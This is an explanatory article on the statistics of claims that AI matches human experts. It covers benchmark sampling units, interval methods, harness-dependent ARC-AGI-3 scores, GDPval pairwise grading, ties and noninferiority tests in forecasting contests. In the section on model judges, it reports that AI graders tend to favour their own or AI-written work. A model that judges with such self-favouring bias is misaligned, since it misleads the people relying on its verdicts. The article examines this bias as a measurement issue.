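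Neuhof and Benjamini could separate fifteen models cleanly on MMLU, the test with 57 subjects, when they treated each answer as a unit, but not when they treated each subject as one. The choice of unit explains the difference because it changes both the number of units and how much the gap between two models varies from one unit to the next. When they used each of the 100 prompt wordings as a unit, the models separated again. A random 57 wordings gave consistent results, so having more wordings than subjects was not the reason. A model's advantage over other models depends much more on the subject than on the wording. In clinical knowledge, the models fell into several distinct groups, while in virology nearly all of them were indistinguishable.

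The same applies to experts. An AI that matches physicians on average across ten specialties could be well ahead in some and well behind in others. If the claim is about medicine as a whole, including specialties that were not on the test, the relevant sample size is the number of specialties, and ten is small even with a thousand questions in each.

A very large number of answers can also make trivial differences statistically significant. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted only leads of more than two percentage points, the models' possible ranks overlapped even when each answer was treated as a separate unit.

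### Small tests and perfect scores

All these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines how well intervals work with fewer observations, using 80,000 simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true scores. The standard 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests, and less often on shorter ones. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

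Two alternatives to the standard formula worked well for a single score. The Wilson interval avoids estimating the standard error from the observed score. A Bayesian interval starts by treating every true score from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both run from about 84% to 100%, whereas the standard formula gives an interval of zero width. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried for paired comparisons on short tests, only the Bayesian intervals were reliable. In their simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value at the stated rate.

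Miller's method assumes a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands, so their disagreement with Miller is narrower than their title suggests. But because experts are expensive, comparisons with them often use few questions.

Mercor's accounting study is an extreme case. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 of its attempts, but there were only four tasks. If an AI passes each of *n* independent tasks with probability *p*, it passes all of them with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. Setting that equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on its pass rate:

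*p* = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

The bound is about 86% with 20 tasks and about 47% with four. The 86% is a reasonable bound on how often Opus 5 would pass these same four tasks if Mercor ran it again. For a claim about accountants' work, the relevant bound is the 47%, which applies to the share of similar accounting tasks that Opus 5 would pass. That bound varies somewhat with the method, and the Bayesian calculation gives 55%.

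Even the 47% holds only if the four tasks are a random sample of the work in question. Mercor simplified them from its accounting benchmark, whose writers had designed the tasks to make AI models fail. The highest score on the full benchmark, where the tasks are harder, was 71.5%. This is consistent with the perfect score on the simplified tasks, but it shows how far performance can fall on related work.

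The study provides better evidence about how other accountants would do on these tasks than about how the AI would do on other tasks. All 12 accountants fell short of full marks. By the same formula, with 95% confidence, at most 22% of comparable accountants would match Opus 5 on these four tasks. For new tasks, the simplest test counts how often the AI beat the accountants' average, which was four times out of four. If each side were equally likely to win a task, the AI would win all four one time in 16, so the one-sided p-value is 0.06. A test that also used the size of the leads could give a lower p-value, but with four tasks it would depend heavily on assumptions about how leads vary. Testing a few dozen more tasks would show how far the AI's clear lead on these four extends.

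### The size of the errors

In a pass rate, a near miss and a disaster count the same. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) examined how large the errors were. They used a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians each wrote one program to analyze 7,700 artificial datasets, without seeing the data. The program had to estimate the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. The organizers knew the true effects because they had generated the outcomes. The researchers gave the same instructions to OpenAI's Codex 5.2 twenty times and compared the resulting programs with nine entries from PhD-level teams.

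Three of the AI's programs failed to run. Eight used an existing software package and had errors similar in size to those of mid-ranking human entries, although their 95% intervals contained the truth less often. Five went badly wrong, with typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome. On this scale, a treatment effect of 0.8 counts as large. Across the human entries, the typical error had a standard deviation of only 0.029.

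The mean error of the 17 programs that ran is about 19 billion, but almost all of it comes from two programs, so the mean is useless here. A median would hide the serious failures completely. It is more informative to report how often a system fails seriously, with an interval. Eight of the twenty programs crashed or went badly wrong, a rate of 40% with a Wilson interval from 22% to 61%.

The 7,700 datasets are enough to measure each program's accuracy very well, but the comparison with people is still imprecise because it rests on one assignment, 20 runs and nine teams. Another assignment might suit the AI better or worse.

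Better instructions might have helped, but Perrett and colleagues argue that writing them would take a statistician's expertise. They answer the objection that the eight good programs show the AI is capable of expert work by arguing that consistency is part of being an expert. That is persuasive if the AI works unsupervised. With supervision, many of the failures would matter less, because running each program once on invented data would have exposed the three that crashed and probably those with errors in the billions. The program with an error of 3 would have been harder to catch. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since Codex 5.2, so the failure rate is out of date, but it is still worth measuring.

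### Uncertainty that no interval contains

None of these intervals account for the choice of test setup, which can change a score substantially. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported a score of 62.7% for the same model on the standard setup. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one score per model, lists GPT-6.2 Astra as reaching 100% in November but doesn't name the setup.

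These scores come from 55 games. If a model's scores on individual games had a standard deviation of 40 points, the sampling error would be about 11 points either way. Changing the setup moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The choice of setup affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the adapter against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard setup.

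ARC Prize and OpenAI had already argued about this in August over GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup, while ARC Prize wanted the same conditions for every company. ARC Prize also had reason to distrust special setups. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes software built around Claude Opus 4.6 that raised its score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

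That objection is weaker against the adapter, which contains no strategies for particular games. The standard setup is better for ranking models under equal conditions, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

The human side of the comparison also needs care, because the players in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* were more than 450 members of the public, not experts, and only about ten of them tried each game. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the middle two counts. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the marks for that level. The baseline was originally the second-best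 player's count, but ARC Prize changed it because one lucky early choice could decide a level.

People who got stuck on a level do not count toward its baseline. In the 25 games for which ARC Prize published individual results, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Two of the games had only two finishers each, so the slower of the two sets the baseline for the last level. The claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two people solved each one. A typical tester would score well below 100%, because later levels carry more weight and many testers never reached them.

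With its adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that the model with its adapter outperforms typical members of the public at unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize did not recruit expert puzzle solvers, so how it compares with them is unknown.

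## When people or models judge whose work is better

A sales forecast, a care plan or a legal memo has no answer key, so researchers usually compare an AI with professionals by giving both the same assignment and asking a judge which result is better. In a blinded pairwise comparison, the judge sees both pieces side by side without knowing who made them. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the AI's work or calls the two equal.

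OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best-known example, describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with a deliverable made by a person, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a report. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and used these to compare models with people.

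Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work. They read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. The researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, so each model received nine grades per task, or 1,980 in total. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%.

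The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. They acknowledge that graders may have guessed which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognized an AI's work could have rated it higher or lower as a result.

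### Ties and the mark of equality

A win-or-tie rate of 50% looks like parity, but it is parity only if there are no ties. Suppose a share *t* of comparisons are ties. An AI exactly as good as the expert wins half of the rest and loses half, so its wins plus ties come to

(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2.

| Ties | Wins plus ties if the AI equals the expert | Wins and losses behind a score of 50% |
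|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% and 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 40% and 50% |
| 20% | 60% | 30% and 50% |
| 40% | 70% | 10% and 50% |

If ties count as wins and make up 20% of comparisons, an AI that scores 50% has lost five comparisons for every three it won. Counting each tie as half a win avoids this problem, because an AI that wins as often as it loses always scores 50%. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately is better still, since readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

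The same arithmetic can support a strong claim for an AI when its win-or-tie rate is high enough. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported GDPval win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.5 to be merely equal to the experts, about 70% of its comparisons would have to be ties, which is hard to believe for work this varied. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35% would be enough. That is still a lot of ties, but the conclusion that Gemini beats the experts depends more on its share of ties, which the win-or-tie rate doesn't show.

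### The interval around 47.6%

If each of the 220 tasks gives one independent comparison, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of 47.6% has a standard error of √(0.476 × 0.524 / 220), or 3.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 41% to 54%. The interval includes 50%, but it excludes equal performance between the model and the experts if more than about 8% of the comparisons were ties.

Nine gradings per task narrow the interval a little. Treating all 1,980 gradings as independent would give 45% to 50%, but the agreement between GDPval's graders suggests a correlation of about 0.4 within a task, and allowing for that gives roughly 43% to 52%. All the gradings of a task also use the same human deliverable, so averaging them cannot correct for an expert who did an unusually good or bad job. Only more tasks, or deliverables from more experts, would correct for that.

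### What disagreement between judges does to the score

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each grader's judgment as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the expert's. They defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders had tossed coins.

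A simple model shows what this means for a parity claim. Suppose one deliverable in each pair really is better, and each grader independently picks it with probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and setting this to 70.8% gives a *q* of about 82%. If the AI's work is really better on a share *p* of tasks, the expected score is

½ + (2*q* − 1)(*p* − ½).

Random disagreement adds noise and also pulls every score toward 50%. An AI whose work is better on only 20% of tasks would score 31%, which makes a clearly inferior AI look closer to parity. Large AI leads are also understated, since an AI that was better on every task would score only 82%.

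Averaging more gradings makes the score more precise but does not remove this pull. Taking the majority verdict of three graders on each pair would reduce it, because the majority would be right about 92% of the time. This model of grading is crude, since graders agree more when one deliverable is obviously worse, and two professionals sometimes want different things. When they do, there may be no correct verdict, and the score measures how many professionals prefer the AI's work.

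OpenAI checked some of the verdicts by asking other experts in the same occupation to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. In about 23% of these new ratings, the expert thought the AI's work was better. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human version. Experts rated the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of cases, including roughly 3% where they rated it catastrophic. A win-or-tie rate counts all these losses equally, although a company would care far more about the catastrophic ones.

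### A taste that judges share

Judges can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Suppose an AI's work is exactly as good as the experts' on substance, but judges prefer long, polished documents, so the AI wins 55% of comparisons instead of 50%. With 200 comparisons and no ties, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 48% to 62%, which still includes the true value of 50%. With 2,000, it would run from about 53% to 57%, which excludes it. The larger study would be more misleading because extra comparisons reduce random error but not the five-point bias.

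Presentation seems to have influenced the judgments in GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, and Claude did better overall. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when it was prompted to check its layouts, avoid odd characters and cut excess words. The new prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. But the prompt also asked GPT-5 to check for correctness, so presentation may not explain the whole gain.

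Scoring substance and presentation separately helps show when presentation could sway judges' overall preferences. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, does this in AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. It found that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on analytical quality but worse on presentation (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Judges who cared mainly about presentation could have preferred the older model.

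A preference for polished work can be reasonable, as when a client rejects a slide deck with text running off the page. It becomes a bias when people treat the result of the comparison as a measure of accuracy or professional judgment.

### Models as judges

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, many researchers now have a model do it. OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It agreed with experts less often on work from OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favor their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks that the grader could not handle reliably, such as those requiring internet access. They do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

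A more recent check comes from *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), which used the 220 GDPval tasks to estimate how much valuable work AI systems do per unit of energy. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%) involving the model GLM 5.2. This looks about as good as the agreement between GDPval's human graders, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 55%, barely better than a coin toss, to 84%. The two agreement rates are also not quite comparable, because Zeinali and colleagues counted only whether the AI lost, while Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when one grader saw a tie and the other didn't.

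Three model judges agreed with one another on 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons. This is mildly reassuring about noise but is little evidence against bias, since models that learned from similar text may share the same biases.

Agreement also doesn't measure the direction of the errors, which matters more for a parity claim. Gemini and the experts disagreed on nine of the 32 comparisons. If Gemini favored the AI in five of these and the human in four, its errors would nearly cancel, raising the AI's win-or-tie rate by only 3 points. If it favored the AI in all nine, they would raise the rate by 28 points. Agreement would be 71.9% in both cases. A useful validation would therefore compare the model's and the experts' win-or-tie rates on the same pairs, as well as measure how often they agree.

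In one of the study's main findings, GLM 5.2 matched or beat experts working alone about twice as often as it matched or beat experts who had used AI. The obvious explanation is that AI helped the experts do better work. Part of the difference could also come from the judge. If it favors the way AI writes, GLM 5.2 had an unfair advantage over experts working alone that it lost against experts who had used AI. Having people grade a larger sample could help separate the two explanations.

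### The Harvard study of referee reports

Model judges produced an unusually lopsided result in October 2026. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 unpublished papers with 134 reviews by human experts. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen academics to give authors detailed feedback before they submit to a journal. This is a stronger baseline than ordinary peer review, which is usually unpaid.

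GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged every pair of reviews twice, with the order reversed the second time. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI review won all 132 decided pairs, and in the other two, the choice changed with the order. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that a figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, an unexplained difference that hardly affects the conclusion.

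People gave their opinions too, though they did not all answer the same question.

| Who judged | What they judged | Verdict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AI review against human review, 134 pairs | AI better in 132 | 95% to over 99% |
| Three former journal editors | AI review against human review, 10 pairs each | AI better in 26 of 30 judgments | 70% to 95% |
| Authors of the papers | The human review they had received | High or very high quality, 65 of 74 | 78% to 93% |

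The authors rated the human reviews as good, but their ratings don't show whether the AI's reviews were better. The editors compared the two and clearly preferred the AI's. The interval for that preference treats the 30 judgments as independent. If the three editors saw the same ten pairs, the interval could be as wide as 56% to 97%, which is still above half.

GPT-5.5 chose the AI review 98.5% of the time, compared with 87% for the editors. If the editors' true preference rate had also been 98.5%, they would have picked the human review four or more times in 30 in only about one study in a thousand. GPT-5.5 may have favored the AI reviews more because it shares some of Claude's preferences. Or the AI reviews may really have been better nearly every time, and the editors were less consistent judges. Graders as inconsistent as those in GDPval would choose the better review only about 82% of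 the time, close to the editors' 87%. Thirty judgments are too few to tell which explanation is right.

King and Worthington checked whether taste could explain the AI's advantage. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the advantage remained when they compared only reviews of similar length and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. A simple preference for length or fluent prose is therefore an unlikely explanation. A subtler preference, such as one for reviews that cover every topic evenly, could still affect the judgments after a rewrite.

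GPT-5.5 also made its overall ranking from the reviews alone, and the editors had not read the papers either. This is a weakness because a confident criticism that misreads a paper can look excellent to someone who has not read it. King and Worthington therefore repeated the comparison and gave GPT-5.5 the full paper. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

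They also checked individual claims against the papers. They found an error in 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims by the version of Claude without web access (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviewers (15.9%). This is probably the best evidence in the study, because the paper provides a standard of correctness and the result depends much less on taste.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) relays several criticisms of the methods. One is that a language model generated the dimensions on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and nobody measured how well they matched dimensions that people would choose. This weakens the results for separate areas such as methods and framing, where GPT-5.5 ranked the AI's review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, but it does not affect the editors' overall choices or the count of errors. A more serious criticism is that the editors may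 have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects, because judging whether a review has found a paper's most important flaw takes someone who knows the field.

Judges can also assess reviews point by point. In CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, 45 expert scientists rated each point in AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals for correctness, significance and evidence. This leaves less room for the verdict to depend on how polished the whole review is.

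The Harvard results are good evidence that AI reviews are at least as useful as those of human experts, on the points that judges can assess by reading them. A small advantage on every paper would be enough to produce a win rate near 100%, so that rate does not show that the AI's reviews were much better. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers, or test how well the reviews would help editors decide what to publish.

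### GDPval in 2026 and the GDPval-AA ratings

EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra. The April scores were already high enough to make the original measure less useful. If human graders pick the better work only about 82% of the time, a score in the mid-80s is close to the highest the method can produce, although that maximum is higher when the AI's work is clearly better. A gap like the one between GPT-5.5 (84.9%) and GPT-5.4 (83.0%) may then be due more to the graders than to the models.

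GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's tasks, avoids this ceiling by comparing models with one another. Like Arena, it reports Elo ratings. A model rated *d* points above another should win a share

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

of their comparisons. In September, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-5.6 Sol should win about 56 comparisons in 100. Astra had taken only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may simply have worked less on each deliverable.

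The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. A rating by itself therefore doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a human expert, and neither does a rise in ratings. Every model could gain 300 points on an old reference model and still produce worse work than professionals, or all of them could have passed the professionals long ago.

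One could estimate the experts' place on the scale from a model that has also competed against them. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with GDPval's experts, which would put them about 300 points below it if ties count as wins. If 20% of the comparisons were ties and each counted as half a win, the gap would be about 190 points. The calculation also assumes that the judges in both tests use the same criteria and that quality lies on a single scale. A model could beat other models through better formatting and still lose to accountants who catch errors in the totals.

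Including experts' work in the same comparisons as the models' work would be more reliable. The experts would then have their own rating and uncertainty interval, based on the same tasks and judges. Those judges would need to include people from the relevant occupations, because a model judge biased toward AI writing would rate the experts too low, and more comparisons wouldn't correct that.

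## Showing equality instead of failing to find a difference

In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Metaculus, the forecasting website that ran the tournament, had found that the professionals led by 1.25 points in the spring, with a p-value of about 0.49.

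The summer result is weaker evidence of parity than the spring result, even though its gap is smaller and its p-value is higher. The spring data put the bots' gap between −4.9 and 2.4 points with 95% confidence, while the summer p-value implies an interval of roughly −6.5 to 6. The summer average was noisier, and noise raises the p-value as well as widening the interval.

Testing on fewer questions makes it easier to find no significant difference. In the first quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by 17.7 points, with a p-value of 0.001. If Metaculus had found the same average gap on one-fourth as many questions, the p-value would have been about 0.11, and by the usual convention the bots would have been "statistically indistinguishable" from the professionals.

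Many parity claims about forecasting use the phrase "statistically indistinguishable." *AIA Forecaster* (2025) concludes that AI can match or exceed expert forecasters because its system's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) defines parity as being statistically indistinguishable. However, showing parity requires a test that a small or noisy study will usually fail.

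### The noninferiority test

A noninferiority test checks whether the AI is worse than the experts by less than a margin, written Δ. It has four steps.

1. Before seeing the data, choose Δ, the largest deficit that would still count as matching the experts.
2. Take as the null hypothesis that the AI is worse by Δ or more.
3. Calculate *t* = (gap + Δ) / SE, where SE is the standard error of the gap.
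4. If *t* is above about 1.65, reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level and call the AI noninferior.

An ordinary test assumes no difference until the data show one. A test designed to show equality starts by assuming that the AI falls short of the experts, so a developer cannot benefit from testing too little.

Metaculus scores a yes/no question by comparing the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

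100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the professionals give the eventual outcome a probability of 60% and the bots give it 57%, the bots score −5.1. A margin of 5 points therefore allows the bots to give that outcome about 5% less probability than the professionals, in relative terms. In the spring, the gap was −1.25 and its standard error was 1.82, so *t* is (−1.25 + 5) / 1.82 = 2.06 and the p-value is 0.02, which means the bots were noninferior by this margin. In the summer, the standard error was about 3.2, *t* was about 1.5 and the p-value was about 0.07, so the test did not show that they were noninferior.

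Equivalently, the AI passes at the 5% level if the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for the gap is above −Δ. In the spring the lower end was −4.3, so it passed. Medical trials often use a stricter 2.5% level, which corresponds to the 95% interval. The spring result narrowly passes that too, with a lower end of −4.87.

### Two one-sided tests for equivalence

A noninferiority test is enough for most claims that AI has matched experts, because the claim would still stand if the AI turned out to be better. But sometimes a difference in either direction is a problem. For example, a model that replaces expert graders should not give the AI being graded more or fewer wins than the experts would.

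To show equivalence, researchers use two one-sided tests. One is the noninferiority test, and the other tests the null hypothesis that the AI is better by Δ or more, using the statistic (Δ − gap) / SE. The AI is equivalent to the experts only if both tests reject, so the p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two. In the spring tournament the p-values were 0.02 and less than 0.001, so the teams were equivalent to within 5 points.

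The two tests need no correction, although running two tests normally raises the chance of a false positive. The bots cannot be both at least 5 points worse and at least 5 points better, so at most one null hypothesis is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is still 5%. Running both tests is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −Δ and Δ.

### Six seasons of professionals against bots

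The table applies a 5-point margin to Metaculus's six comparisons. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the first five intervals, and the last is an estimate from the p-value.

| Season | Bots' gap | 95% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Bots worse, but perhaps by less than 5 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | Inconclusive |
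| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Bots worse by more than 5 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Bots worse by more than 5 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | Equal to within 5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | Inconclusive |

The fourth quarter of 2024 shows what can go wrong with a claim of "no significant difference". The p-value was 0.079, just short of significance, but the interval included deficits as large as 18.8 points. Metaculus measured a deficit within that range, 17.7 points, in the next quarter. With a margin of 5 points, the noninferiority test gives a p-value of about 0.78, which is no evidence of parity. Someone who had announced parity based on the 0.079 would have had to withdraw the claim three months later. The bots need not have become any worse in that time, since the data from all four early seasons are consistent with a steady deficit of about 15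 points.

The spring and summer results of 2026 are much closer to zero. If the true gap was the same in both seasons, combining them gives a gap of −1.0 points, with a 95% interval of about −4.1 to 2.1. If 5 points is an acceptable margin, that is fairly good evidence that a team of the best bots now forecasts about as accurately as a team of professionals on questions like these. Metaculus was more cautious about the spring result alone, which it said "should not be confused with a tie".

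The design is strong. Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from those it had planned for the bots, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It picked the ten bots by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. The professionals had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period, which may have given them slightly more recent news.

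The earlier results also make the recent ones more believable. A test that measures skill badly will show no difference between any two forecasters, but the same tournament showed a 20-point difference in 2025, so it can evidently detect one.

Two groups can have similar average scores and still differ on other measures. In the spring, the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, with an interval of about 54% to 72%. The average was close because the bots tended to win by more when they won. A logarithmic score gives great weight to rare surprises. If the bots had given a 2% chance to one event that happened and the professionals had given it 10%, that question alone would have put the bots 161 points behind and shifted the average difference by 1.6 points, more than the entire spring gap.

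The result also applies to teams, including a carefully chosen team of bots. The best single bot scored 4.5 points below the professional team in the spring. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points in the summer.

### Choosing the margin

The results of these tests depend on the margin, Δ. With a margin of 4 points instead of 5, the spring p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.07, and the bots fail the test. A researcher who has already seen the data can nearly always find a margin that produces the preferred answer, so the margin has to be set beforehand, ideally in a public protocol.

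One way to choose the equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as equal, is to consider how much harm a deficit would do. A hospital might accept an AI that misses one more cancer per thousand scans than its radiologists do, because it reads the scans overnight, but reject one that misses five more.

Where costs are hard to estimate, a sensible alternative is to set the margin as a fraction of the gap between experts and the public. Suppose experts get 80% of a set of tasks right and members of the public get 60%. A quarter of that gap is 5 points, and an AI that passes with this margin has kept at least three quarters of the experts' advantage over the public. A margin of 20 points would be far too wide, because an ordinary member of the public could pass. Drug researchers reason similarly when they require a new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's advantage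 over a placebo.

This method also helps identify tasks on which a parity claim means little because they hardly need expertise. If experts score 80% and the public 78%, a quarter of the gap is half a point, and few studies could measure the AI's score that precisely.

Differences among the experts help show whether a 5-point margin is reasonable. In the spring, the average scores of Metaculus's ten professionals, measured against all participants, ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. Five points is most of that range, and some of the range is due to luck, so the margin is generous. A margin of 2 or 3 points would be easier to defend, but the results from neither season of 2026 would meet it.

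PANORAMA, an international study published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2025, set its margin in advance. It compared an AI system with 68 radiologists at detecting pancreatic cancer on CT scans from 391 patients, using the multi-reader multi-case design. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader would score 1. In their protocol, the researchers set the margin at 0.05 and planned to test for superiority only if the AI proved noninferior.

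The AI scored 0.92 and the radiologists averaged 0.88, and the AI passed the tests for both noninferiority and superiority. Because the researchers had fixed the order of the tests, the superiority test needed no stricter threshold. The noninferiority margin of 0.05 was larger than the AI's lead of 0.04. If the radiologists had been 0.04 ahead instead, a large enough study could still have shown the AI to be noninferior, so the estimated gap matters as well as the test result.

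Margins can also add up. If a developer shows that its first model is within 5 points of the experts and each new version is within 5 points of the last, the third version could be 15 points behind the experts without failing any test. Comparing every version with the experts avoids this.

### The ForecastBench claim

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. The best system was from Cassi AI, which has several models research a question and then combines their forecasts. The institute tested each system against the null hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

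Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes/no questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. The basic measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

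The human forecasts are much older than the AI forecasts. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. The human baseline is their median forecast on each question. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that there are "zero overlapping questions" between the superforecasters and the latest AI systems.

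To compare them anyway, the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, while the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. In August, Cassi's adjusted score on its own, later questions was −0.0220. Cassi therefore beat the market by slightly more than the superforecasters did.

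Dominus gives a 95% interval for each of these scores, and the errors in the scores should be roughly independent because the questions are different. The 95% interval for Cassi's lead of 0.005 then runs from 0.020 behind the superforecasters to 0.029 ahead. The institute correctly reported that an AI system had ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time, but a lead of 0.4 standard errors is hardly any evidence that Cassi is better.

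Whether the data show parity depends on the margin. In its earlier post, the institute put the superforecasters' overall lead over the best AI at 0.017 and described that lead as about one year of AI progress. With a margin of half that lead, 0.0085, the noninferiority test for Cassi on market questions gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the data do not show parity. With the full 0.017 as the margin, the p-value is about 0.04 and Cassi passes, but an AI could then count as matching superforecasters while trailing by as much as the institute had recently considered a clear human lead.

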